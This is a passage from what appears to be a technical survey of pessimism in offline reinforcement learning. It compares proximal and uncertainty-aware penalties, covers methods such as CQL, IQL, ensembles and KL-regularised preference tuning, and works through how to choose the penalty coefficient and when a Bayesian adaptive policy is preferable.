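The proximal penalty does not shrink as data accumulate. In an earlier example, doctors gave an old treatment to 9,500 patients, of whom 60% survived, and a new one to 500, of whom 80% survived. There is only one decision, so $\gamma$ is 0 and the penalty is $\alpha$ times the share of patients whose treatment changes. Moving 1% of patients to the new treatment raises average survival by 0.002 and adds $0.01\alpha$ to the penalty. If $\alpha$ is above 0.2, the learner keeps the doctors' mix of treatments however many records it has, and 61% of patients survive. The uncertainty-aware learner chooses the new treatment, and a hundred times as much data would cut its penalty on that treatment from 0.066 to 0.0066.

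If $\alpha$ is below 0.2, the proximal learner gives everyone the new treatment. It would do the same if there were records of only 100 patients and four of the five given the new treatment had survived, because the proportions are unchanged. An uncertainty-aware learner would then keep the old treatment, because its penalty for five records is 0.66. The proximal learner can therefore be too cautious with a large dataset and not cautious enough with a small one.

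A high coefficient $\alpha$ turns the proximal method into imitation. The values of two actions can differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so changing a share $x$ of decisions gains at most $x/(1-\gamma)$ and incurs a penalty of $\alpha x/(1-\gamma)^2$. Once $\alpha$ reaches $1-\gamma$, no change can gain more than its penalty. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this happens at $\alpha = 0.01$, near the bottom of the permitted range.

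Below that threshold, the best proximal policy keeps the behaviour policy's probability for every action whose estimate is close enough to the highest one, and moves the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimate. In the 1,000-action bandit, that is a bad action that gave a reward on its only trial. For any $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 1, the proximal learner takes the good action 91% of the time, as in the data, and gives nearly all of the other 9% to this bad action. It gets a reward of about 0.90, no more than copying the data would give, while the uncertainty-aware learner gets 0.99.

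Uncertainty-aware learners may also do best by randomising. Suppose two actions have two records each. If the learner applies Hoeffding's inequality to the whole policy instead of to each action, the margin of error is 29% smaller for choosing between them with a fair coin than for always taking one, because the coin policy's estimate uses all four records. A pessimistic learner would then choose at random when the two actions look equally good.

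### The experiments of 2020

Buckman and colleagues tested their predictions in the 8 by 8 grid described earlier. A move went in a random direction 20% of the time, each combination of square and move had its own chance of a reward, and the discount factor was 0.99. They compared four learners: one that copied the behaviour policy, a naive one, an uncertainty-aware one with a penalty based on counts, and a proximal one. They averaged each result over 1,000 trials.

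In one experiment, every dataset had 2,000 transitions, and the behaviour policy ranged from random to optimal. In the other, the behaviour policy acted randomly half the time, and the dataset grew from one transition to 200,000. The uncertainty-aware learner did best. The proximal learner's results tracked those of imitation but were somewhat better. As the data grew, the naive and uncertainty-aware learners approached the best possible policy, but the proximal learner did not.

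The difference comes from the penalties. The uncertainty penalty was one over the square root of the number of records for each combination, so with evenly spread data, going from 2,000 transitions to 200,000 would cut it from about 0.36 to 0.036. The proximal penalty would stay the same. It was equivalent to an $\alpha$ of 0.0001 in the formula above, well below the level that forces imitation.

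The second set of experiments used neural networks in the four simplified Atari games from the MinAtar collection. Each dataset had 500,000 transitions, and the behaviour policies ranged from near-optimal to random. Each result was averaged over three trials. The pessimistic learner was proximal, because the researchers knew of no valid way to compute the uncertainty term for a neural network. It imitated good behaviour policies well and improved on more random ones.

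The exception was Freeway, where the pessimistic learner barely improved on imitation, even on the partly random data that made the naive learner nearly optimal. A proximal penalty can fail in this way when the data are good enough for a naive learner, because the penalty remains even when little uncertainty is left. With three trials, though, it is hard to tell a general weakness from a training problem. The researchers report that performance swung widely during training, and that they needed about 250,000 training steps between updates of the target values, whereas earlier papers typically used fewer than 10,000.

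The evidence that uncertainty-aware learners beat proximal ones comes from the grid experiments, where counting records gives a valid measure of uncertainty. The neural network experiments compared a proximal learner only with naive learning and imitation.

### How deep learning methods became pessimistic

Most methods that use neural networks apply pessimism indirectly. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) divides them into those that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy and those that change the value estimates.

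A *behaviour-cloning term* is the simplest way to keep a policy close to the data. Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, trace the approach to TD3+BC, a method from 2021. The policy is trained to maximise the estimated value of its action minus a penalty for the distance between that action and the recorded one. If a doctor gave a dose of 0.3 units and the policy proposes 0.5, a squared-distance penalty is 0.04 times the coefficient that sets its weight. The penalty is the same however many similar patients are in the records.

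*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), from 2020, supplements the usual training by pushing down the value estimates for actions outside the data and pushing up those for recorded actions. Buckman and colleagues class it as proximal because it penalises departures from the recorded actions.

*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), from 2021, avoids estimating the values of untried actions. It values a state by an *expectile* of the recorded actions' values, an average that gives more weight to the higher ones. If half of the recorded actions are worth 1 and half are worth 0, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the 0.9 expectile is 0.9. The policy imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that look better than average. IQL can choose well among recorded actions but has little basis for choosing any others.

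*Ensembles* come closest to an uncertainty penalty. The learner trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Their estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and different where data are scarce, so the learner can use the spread as a measure of uncertainty. One method, SAC-N, uses the lowest estimate. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten is 1.54 below, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below. Adding networks therefore makes the method more pessimistic and increases the computation it needs.

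Zhang and colleagues use only two networks and subtract half the difference between their estimates from the average, which is the same as taking the lower estimate. Their policy also has a behaviour-cloning term, so the method both penalises uncertainty and stays close to the data. MOPO, from 2020, instead trains an ensemble to predict the next state and subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from the reward.

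Disagreement among networks is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Networks that make the same mistake agree, so the learner applies no penalty. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, find that methods like SAC-N need large ensembles and often confuse a lack of data with randomness in the outcomes, which more data would not reduce. Upadhyay adds that the scale of the disagreement depends on the task, so a penalty coefficient that suits one task may be far too large or small for another. Buckman and colleagues accept that MOPO has the form of an uncertainty-aware method but think ensembles lack a good theoretical basis.

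### Did proximal methods become obsolete?

Buckman and colleagues advised researchers not to focus on proximal methods. They expected that better ways to estimate a neural network's uncertainty would bring "dramatic performance improvements" and make methods such as CQL obsolete.

Some of the older methods have fallen behind. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports scores on OGBench, a set of simulated control tasks, including four in which a robot arm handles two cubes:

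| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| FQL | 61 | 36 | 22 | 5 |
| Value Flows | 97 | 76 | 73 | 30 |
| The paper's own method | 97 | 82 | 93 | 25 |

The last row has an advantage because it uses the best version of the policy saved during each training run. The gap between IQL and the others is too large for this to matter. But FQL, which also beats IQL, is itself proximal. It trains a flexible model of the actions in the data and keeps the policy close to that model.

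The clearest evidence against the forecast is ReBRAC-v2, a modern successor to TD3+BC that Tarasov and Katzschmann published in August 2026. Its policy can represent several good actions in the same state, and it is trained with three penalties for departing from the data: one for giving the recorded action a low probability, and two for distance from that action. Across ten categories of OGBench tasks, it averages 74.8, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method, and ranks first in eight of them.

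ReBRAC-v2 keeps its policy close to the data but also penalises uncertainty. It trains four value networks and improves its policy using the lowest of their estimates. When it acts, it draws 32 candidate actions, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest minimum estimate, so a low estimate from one network can rule out an action. Other recent methods combine the two approaches more deliberately. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one coefficient for lowering value estimates and another for keeping the policy near the data.

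These results show that a proximal method can perform very well with a suitable coefficient. Tarasov and Katzschmann tried 16 combinations of two coefficients for each OGBench environment. Buckman and colleagues had already objected that such tuning needs trials in the environment. Needing trials is a minor problem in a simulator but a serious one in a hospital.

It also makes the published rankings harder to interpret. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that earlier papers often tuned their methods through extensive, undocumented trials in the environment, and that no method did well on every dataset. They rebuilt many methods from shared components and used the same components to design two new methods, which beat the established ones under a fixed budget of trials. Differences in performance between older methods may therefore come as much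 from tuning and implementation as from the kind of penalty.

The forecast has not come true, but its main condition has not been met either. When the states fit in a table, counts give a valid uncertainty penalty and the case against proximal methods still holds. With neural networks, practitioners have to choose between a crude penalty that is easy to compute and a better-targeted one that they can only approximate.

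### Language models and fixed preference data

Developers face the same choice when they tune a language model on a fixed set of human judgements about which of two responses is better. The usual method maximises an estimated reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, which is a proximal penalty. It often fails to prevent *reward overoptimization*, in which the estimated reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that the KL penalty is too weak. For example, if a model always gives one particular response, and the reference model gives it once in 1,000 times, the KL divergence is 6.9. If the reference model gives it once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8. The penalty doubles, but the coverage coefficient and the data needed for a given guarantee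 rise a thousandfold. Huang and colleagues propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. Their method changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on the judgements without a separate reward model, and its guarantee needs good coverage of only one good policy. Adding ordinary imitation of the reference model's responses to DPO, as several other papers propose, does not give this guarantee in general. The guarantee assumes that each response has a single underlying quality score that explains people's judgements, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve it under more general preferences.

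### Pessimism in unfamiliar situations

Both kinds of penalty depend on which actions happen to be in the data, so they can differ between situations that call for the same action. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that this unevenness, rather than the amount of pessimism, stops a policy from working in situations it has not seen.

The test case is a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder sits at a point on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. The learner trains with the shoulder at four points, 90 degrees apart, and is then tested at 100 other angles. Rotating the arm around the circle doesn't change the task, so the true values of the actions do not depend on the angle.

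Theorem 1 concerns pessimistic values that respect this symmetry, so that they are equal at all four training angles. If a very wide neural network learns to reproduce these values, and the best action's value stays far enough above the others, the network acts optimally at new angles with high probability, however far the pessimistic values lie below the true ones. Theorem 2 shows that in some problems, values that are much less pessimistic but uneven are guaranteed to do worse.

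The proof of Theorem 2 uses a simpler task on a circle. One action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and two others do nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.9 at every angle. The proof then subtracts 1 from the value of the first useless action at 90 degrees, both at 180 and the second at 270, leaving both unchanged at 0. These pairs of values follow a rotation, and a network that continues the rotation between the training points gives the second useless action a value of about 1.11 at 45 degrees. The learner therefore chooses that action over the one worth 1 and repeats it forever, earning nothing. The network produced this overestimate even though none of the values it trained on was too high.

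Weltevrede and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on the arm task, where the best possible return is about 1. The table gives average returns over 50 runs:

| Largest reduction in value | Even, new angles | Uneven, training angles | Uneven, new angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

More pessimism improved the results at new angles when the reductions were even, but worsened them when the reductions were uneven. In the last row, however, the network had already failed at the training angles, so that result does not show the effect of new situations alone.

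The even reductions relied on information that an offline learner would not have. The researchers took nearly optimal values from an online learner and lowered only the values of actions that were not the best. This widens the gap between the best action and the others, so the network's errors are less likely to change which action ranks highest. An offline learner doesn't know which action is best, so it may penalise that one.

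The theorems also assume the policy is already optimal in the training situations. This excludes the most direct harm from too much pessimism, which is rejecting a good action because few records show it. The learner that stays with an old treatment after seeing only 20 patients on a better one is not optimal in its training situation, so the theorems do not cover it. They therefore do not show that a large penalty is safe in offline learning generally.

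The proof of Theorem 1 also has a gap, because it assumes that the lowered values are no larger in magnitude than the true ones. This is false once a large reduction takes the lowered values far below zero, so the proof does not cover unlimited pessimism. The result still held in the experiment, where a reduction of 10 made many values strongly negative.

The practical proposal is to restore the symmetry during training. Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on ten recorded attempts from a single shoulder position. With data from a nearly optimal policy, the return at new angles was 0.49. Adding copies of the data rotated by multiples of 90 degrees raised it to 0.94, and training the policy to give the same output for a state and its rotated copy raised it to 0.98. With data from a policy that acted randomly 60% of the time, the three figures were 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85. Both methods require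 knowing the symmetry in advance. For a robot arm, it can be worked out from the arm's geometry, but it is much harder to say which differences between two patients leave the best treatment unchanged.

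## How the size of the penalty changes the result

Either kind of penalty requires choosing a pessimism coefficient $\alpha$. If it is too small, the learner still picks options that look better in the data than they are, and if it is too large, the learner rejects good options because they appear in few records.

### A guarantee for every coefficient

Buckman and colleagues bound the loss of an uncertainty-aware learner for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. As before, $\mu^\pi$ limits the error in the naive estimate of a policy's value. Their Theorem 3 says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

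$$\text{SubOpt} \;\le\; \inf_\pi \big( [v^* - v^\pi] + (1+\alpha)\,\mu^\pi \big) + (1-\alpha)\,\sup_\pi \mu^\pi$$

The penalties along a policy's path add up to $\alpha\mu^\pi$, so the policy's score is its naive estimate minus $\alpha\mu^\pi$. The naive estimate is at most $\mu^\pi$ too high or too low, so the score is at most $(1-\alpha)\mu^\pi$ too high or $(1+\alpha)\mu^\pi$ too low. Putting these two limits into Theorem 1 proves the result.

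A higher $\alpha$ shrinks the overestimation term, the supremum, and enlarges the underestimation term inside the infimum. Raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 lowers the supremum term by a tenth of the largest uncertainty of any policy, and raises the infimum term by at most a tenth of one policy's uncertainty, which cannot be larger. The bound therefore falls or stays level as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The same proof works for coefficients above 1, where the bound rises or stays level.

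Yet Buckman and colleagues remark that the best $\alpha$ generally lies between the two extremes. Their bound is lowest at $\alpha = 1$, so the remark can't be about the bound, but it makes sense for the learner's actual loss. The bound covers the case where every policy is overrated by as much as its uncertainty permits. Errors that large are rare, but with $\alpha = 1$ the learner always subtracts the full penalty. A smaller coefficient may still remove most overestimates while rejecting fewer good policies.

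### Three actions

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 observations of action A, 50 of B and two of C, with averages of 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00. The true means are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.20, so B is the best action and C was lucky. With three actions and a failure probability of 5%, Hoeffding's margin is $1.43/\sqrt n$, which comes to 0.014 for A, 0.202 for B and 1.012 for C. The learner picks the action with the highest average minus $\alpha$ times the margin:

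| $\alpha$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice | Loss if C is worth 0.20 | Loss if C is worth 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | C | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.49 | B | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.01 | B | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | −0.52 | A | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The scores of C and B are equal when $1.00 - 1.012\alpha = 0.80 - 0.202\alpha$, which gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.25. The scores of A and B are equal at about 1.06. The learner therefore picks C below 0.25, B between 0.25 and 1.06, and A above 1.06.

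The last column shows the results if C's true mean is 1.00. The data are the same, so the learner makes the same choices, but C is now the best action. Any coefficient below 0.25, including zero, is best, and the coefficients that gave no loss before result in a loss of 0.20. An action with a true mean of 0.20 succeeds twice in a row only 4% of the time, so the two successes are some evidence that C is good. How much weight to give them depends on how common good actions like C are, which these records don't show.

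One dataset can be misleading, so it helps to average the loss over many datasets with the same numbers of observations:

| $\alpha$ | Average loss if C is worth 0.20 | Average loss if C is worth 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.28 |

If C is worth 0.20, the average loss is lowest when $\alpha$ is about 0.4. The fully pessimistic learner ($\alpha = 1$) has the highest average loss, above even that of the naive learner ($\alpha = 0$). C misleads the naive learner in only 4% of datasets, while the fully pessimistic learner picks A instead of B in 41%, because B's average has to reach about 0.79 to overcome its larger penalty. Full pessimism still gives the best guarantee, since Theorem 3's limit, computed with margins that cover errors in both directions, falls from 1.22 at $\alpha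 = 0$ to 0.72 at 0.5 and 0.23 at 1.

### What sets the size in theory

The 5% failure probability in this example is a convention. Halving it to 2.5% makes every margin 8% larger, so the learner switches from B to A at $\alpha = 0.98$ instead of 1.06. A learner with $\alpha = 1$ would then pick A in the first dataset and lose 0.20.

PEVI guarantees that its policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the total penalty along the best policy's path. The ideal penalty is therefore the smallest one that still covers the error, and doubling a penalty that was already large enough doubles this limit. The coefficient $\beta$ that Jin and colleagues derived for linear problems grows with the number of steps and the number of features. The next state's value can be as large as the number of steps left, so an error in predicting that state can do more harm in a longer task. With more features,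 the regression can be wrong in more ways. In most problems the failure probability matters less than the length and complexity of the task. With 10 features, 10 steps and 10,000 trajectories, doubling the number of steps slightly more than doubles $\beta$, while making the failure probability a hundred times smaller raises it by only 12%.

Penalties with proven guarantees are usually far too large in practice, and the grid experiments of Buckman and colleagues show by how much. For the grid's 256 combinations of square and move and a 5% failure probability, their version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of

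$$\frac{1}{1-0.99}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2\times 256}{0.05}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n} \;\approx\; \frac{215}{\sqrt n}$$

capped at 100. A move can earn at most 1 point, and this penalty drops below 1 only after about 46,000 records of the same move from the same square. The largest dataset had about 780 per combination, if spread evenly. A learner with the proven penalty would have chosen moves mainly by how often they appeared in the data.

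The researchers chose their penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ through a simple manual search. They called it $\alpha = 1$ because they had absorbed the constants into the coefficient, but it is about 0.005 on the scale of Theorem 3. At that value, the theorem guarantees almost nothing more than it does for a naive learner, yet the uncertainty-aware learner did best in the experiments. The results support penalties that shrink as data accumulate, but the experiments did not test the penalty size that the theory prescribes.

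The proven penalty is so large because it is cautious in several ways whose effects multiply. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variation possible within the range of outcomes, here 0 to 100, even though the states that a move can lead to often have similar values. The bound also has to hold for all 256 combinations at once. Adding up penalties along a path also allows for the errors all having the same sign. If 100 steps have independent errors of equal size, the total error is typically about 10 times one error, but the total penalty is 100 times one penalty.

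Tighter inequalities allow a smaller penalty. Buckman and colleagues suggest empirical Bernstein bounds, which use the variability measured in the data instead of assuming the largest possible variability. For the good action in the 1,000-action bandit, which pays out 99% of the time, the change cuts the margin from 0.023 to about 0.007. The advantage disappears for actions with few records, because the formula must also allow for error in the measured variability.

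### When the learner underestimates its uncertainty

A coefficient of 1 protects the learner only if the measured uncertainty is at least as large as the actual error. If a learner's uncertainty estimates are all one fifth of what they should be, a coefficient of 1 has the same effect as a coefficient of 0.2 with correct estimates. This is below the threshold of 0.25 in the three-action example, so the learner picks C and loses 0.60. In Theorem 3, 80% of the overestimation term remains.

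A larger coefficient corrects the problem if all the uncertainty estimates are too small by the same factor, but not if only some are too small. Suppose the learner estimates the uncertainty of A and B correctly but gives C an uncertainty of 0.10 instead of 1.012, perhaps because the networks in its ensemble all make the same mistake about C. C then outscores B at every coefficient, so the learner never picks B, the best action. It picks C until $\alpha$ exceeds about 4.7, and then it picks A.

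An accurate ranking of uncertainties matters more than their scale. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied learners that build a model of the environment from the data and then train inside it. It compared several penalties with the model's true prediction error in a simulation of a one-legged hopping robot, and the variance of an ensemble followed that error most closely. This comparison was possible because the true dynamics of a simulator are known. In a hospital, researchers could check predictions against held-out records, but only for treatments that appear in the records.

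More data does not necessarily make calibration easier. Chenreddy and Delage point out that uncertainty can persist even in a large dataset if the behaviour policy is biased. A rule that lowers the coefficient as the dataset grows could therefore remove the penalty where the learner still needs it.

### How sharply returns fall

Researchers who use neural networks generally choose the penalty coefficient by trying several values in a simulator. The values they report can't be compared between methods, because the coefficient multiplies a different quantity in each, but how the results change with the coefficient is informative.

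The clearest recent sweep comes from *DAIL* (2025), a method for training agents to follow written instructions. It uses the penalty from conservative Q-learning (CQL). The tests used high-quality data from BabyAI, a set of simple grid-world tasks, with three training runs per setting:

| Weight of the CQL penalty | Score on one task, PutNext | Score on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44.0 | 83.7 |
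| 0.5 | 57.4 | 88.1 |
| 1 | 56.2 | 87.7 |
| 2 | 57.9 | 89.2 |
| 5 | 44.8 | 85.2 |
| 10 | 35.7 | 82.8 |

Any penalty weight from 0.5 to 2 works about equally well. Above or below that range, the PutNext score drops by about 13 points but the average over all tasks drops by only about 4, so the average can hide a serious loss on one task.

Other methods also work with a broad range of coefficients. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ensemble to form a lower confidence bound, and its performance drops only when the coefficient is very small or very large. In *QPILOTS* (2026), the coefficient sets how strongly the estimated values steer a policy trained on the data, so a larger number means less caution. The method did best between 0.1 and 0.5 on most groups of tasks, and its performance declined gently on either side. On one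 set of puzzles, however, it barely succeeded at any value below 1 and began to work only at 2. Someone who chose the coefficient from the other tasks would have concluded that the method could not solve these puzzles.

The decline can be steep when there is no penalty. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines CQL's penalty with value estimates that each draw on several recorded steps. A setting called $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, pulls these estimates towards the value of the behaviour policy. On a dataset from a partly trained walking robot, with $\lambda = 0.3$, the method scored 85.1 with a penalty coefficient of 1 and −0.2 without the penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The average estimated value was about 335 with the penalty and about 400 billion without it.

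They also ran a test in which they knew the true values. They collected 200,000 steps from a walker whose policy scored 20. That policy had a true value of about 193, and the near-optimal policy they trained for comparison had a true value of about 268.

| Learner | Coefficient | Average estimated value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 0 | 439 | 0.1 |
| With penalty, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 5 | 174 | 81.3 |
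| With penalty, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 5 | 130 | 63.5 |
| CQL | 5 | 76 | 45.9 |

Without the penalty, the learner's estimates were far above the value of even the near-optimal policy, and it learned nothing useful. All three learners with a penalty had average estimates below the value of the policy that collected the data, yet all three beat that policy. Those that underestimated less performed better. The same coefficient of 5 produced very different amounts of pessimism, so a coefficient that suits one method may not suit another.

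In this test, too little pessimism hurt performance more than too much. This pattern is likely with proximal penalties such as CQL's, because the learned policy approaches the behaviour policy as the coefficient grows. Excess caution therefore reduces performance by at most the gap between the behaviour policy and the best one. The loss has no such limit when the penalty is too small, because the learner may end up with a policy far worse than the one that produced its data.

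### How the data move the peak

By the same argument, heavy penalties should be cheap when good policies collected the data and expensive when bad ones did. Kim and Oh tried seven coefficients from 0.1 to 10, each with eight values of $\lambda$, on datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for simulated robots. These coefficients worked best:

| Source of the data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
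|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Partly trained policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Records of training up to that level | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Expert policy | 3 | 10 | 1 |

For the first two robots, the best coefficient is 30 to 100 times as high for expert data as for random data. For Walker2d, it hardly changes, but the best $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 for the partly trained policy to 0.99 for the expert, so the learner becomes more cautious through $\lambda$ instead of the penalty.

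A small coefficient suits random data for two reasons. Staying close to a random policy is a poor strategy, and random behaviour tries many actions, so fewer are poorly covered. The D4RL datasets don't separate these reasons, because their expert data come from a better policy and also cover fewer actions. Theorem 3 addresses only the second reason, coverage. A narrow record of bad decisions would be the hardest case, since a small penalty would leave many actions overrated and a large one would make the learned policy repeat the bad decisions.

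Other studies agree only in part. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trained policies inside a learned model and found that heavy penalties clearly hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets and made little difference on mixed expert data. But in the *DAIL* experiments, heavy penalties hurt performance even though the data were good. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a weight of 5, compared with 0.5 or 1, noticeably lowered returns on two running tasks but made little difference on a simple navigation task. Its explanation for one of the running tasks is that the data already contained informative trajectories, so strong caution only held the policy back.

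The dataset alone does little to determine the penalty coefficient. Upadhyay, whose penalty comes from ensemble disagreement, set the coefficient to zero on two of nine D4RL datasets and to 0.5 on the rest. Upadhyay's reason was that the two consist largely of training records, which cover their region densely. But one of them is the HalfCheetah dataset that mixes data from partly trained and expert policies, which are not training records. On that dataset, the best coefficient in Kim and Oh's search was 10, the highest they tried.

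The best penalty size also depends on other settings. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learners usually did better when they both simulated much longer sequences inside their models and used larger penalties. Errors accumulate over more steps in a longer simulation, so changing the length means choosing the penalty coefficient again.

A learned model's predicted rewards are a poor guide to choosing the size of the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trained policies for a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, inside a model learned from an expert's records, with a penalty on the model's uncertainty. A penalty coefficient of 1 worked well. At 2 or more, the policy stayed too close to familiar situations. At 0.5 or less, it earned high predicted rewards by exploiting the model's errors,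 so a developer who went by predicted reward alone could easily have chosen a coefficient that was too small.

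## Maximising average return instead of the worst case

A penalty coefficient is hard to choose because the data contain little information about how good the poorly covered options are. A Bayesian learner instead assigns a probability to each environment that could have produced its data and looks for the policy with the highest average return across them, without subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) showed that the best policy by this standard usually adapts as it acts, because the results of its early actions help reveal which environment it is in.

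### Two objectives

Let $J(\pi, M)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and let $\mathcal{M}_D$ be the set of environments that fit the dataset $D$. A pessimistic learner solves

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}_D} J(\pi, M)$$

and a Bayesian learner solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\big[J(\pi, M)\big], \qquad P(M|D) \propto P(M)\,P(D|M)$$

The *prior* $P(M)$ is the learner's belief before it sees the data, and the *posterior* $P(M|D)$ is its belief afterwards. If two environments differ only where there are no data, the data are equally likely under both, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the posterior as in the prior. The preference axioms discussed earlier allow both maximising average return and maximising the worst case.

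Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a driver who has many records of a city's main roads and a few of a side street. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and the side street is equally likely to be clear, which takes 20 minutes, or blocked, which takes 60. A driver who commits to the side street averages 40 minutes. One who looks at the traffic and turns back if necessary takes 20 minutes if the street is clear and, say, 34 if it is blocked, an average of 27. The Bayesian learner therefore tries the side street, while the pessimistic learner takes the main road because its worst case is 30 minutes instead of 34.

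### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues turn the Bayesian objective into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. At the start of each episode, an environment $M$ is drawn from the posterior and kept fixed. The agent sees the ordinary state $s$ but not $M$. A policy's expected return in the POMDP equals its average return over the posterior, so solving the POMDP maximises the Bayesian objective. They call the POMDP *epistemic* because its hidden part represents the learner's ignorance about the environment, which may itself be fully observable.

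As the agent acts, it updates its belief using the history $h$ of what it has seen:

$$P(M|D,h) \propto P(M|D)\,P(h|M)$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs only the current state and this updated belief. The best action in a given state can therefore change over time, and a fixed policy based on the state alone cannot adapt to that change.

They use a corridor to show how poorly a fixed policy can perform. The corridor has an exit at one end, but the data do not show which. The agent starts in the middle, $n$ steps from each end, and loses a point per step. Under an adaptive policy, it walks to one end and, if there is no exit, walks back to the other. With $n = 100$, this takes 100 or 300 steps, or 200 on average. Under a policy that does not depend on where the agent has been, it takes at least $n^2/2$ steps on average, or 5,000.

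This result is stronger evidence for memory than for averaging. A worst-case learner with memory could toss a coin to decide which end to try first, and would average 200 steps wherever the exit was. Most pessimistic methods learn policies without memory, but the worst-case objective does not require that.

### One arm known, the other never tried

A two-armed bandit example in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* shows the difference between the two objectives more clearly. The dataset has 1,000 pulls of one arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and no pulls of the other. The agent then makes 100 choices and sees the reward after each.

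The unseen arm might never give a reward, so a worst-case learner stays with the known arm and earns 50 points on average. In the experiment, agents with a large enough penalty stayed with the known arm however good the unseen arm was. The Bayesian agent explored the unseen arm and then settled on one of the two. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic agents when the unseen arm was worse than the known one, and clearly more when the unseen arm was better.

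A simple adaptive rule shows the size of the stakes. Suppose the agent pulls the unseen arm ten times, keeps it if it pays at least six times, and otherwise returns to the known arm. For the five values tested in the experiment, the average total rewards would be:

| Unseen arm's chance of paying | Always the known arm | Adaptive rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 | −4.9 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 47.1 | −2.9 |
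| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 | +2.8 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 67.3 | +17.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 | +49.0 |

The loss is small because the agent usually abandons a bad arm after ten pulls, while it can keep pulling a good arm for all 100. If the arm's probability of reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the rule gains 10.2 points on average, compared with 12.5 for an agent that knew the probability in advance. A more flexible policy could abandon a failing arm sooner, which would reduce the loss in the first row.

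### When the choice cannot be undone

If the agent must instead choose one arm at the start and keep it for all 100 pulls, the loss from an unseen arm that pays 1% of the time grows from 4.9 points to 49. The gain from one that pays 70% of the time is 20 points, only slightly more than before. If all payout probabilities are equally likely, the unseen arm pays 0.5 points per pull on average, the same as the known arm. The Bayesian learner is then indifferent between the two, and the average gain of 10.2 points disappears.

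The learner's choice now depends on the prior. Suppose the unseen arm pays either 70% or 30% of the time. A learner that must commit should choose it only if the prior gives the 70% rate a probability above 50%. Under the ten-pull rule, the arm is worth trying when that probability is above about 14%. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that a Bayesian policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving its uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from taking the action.

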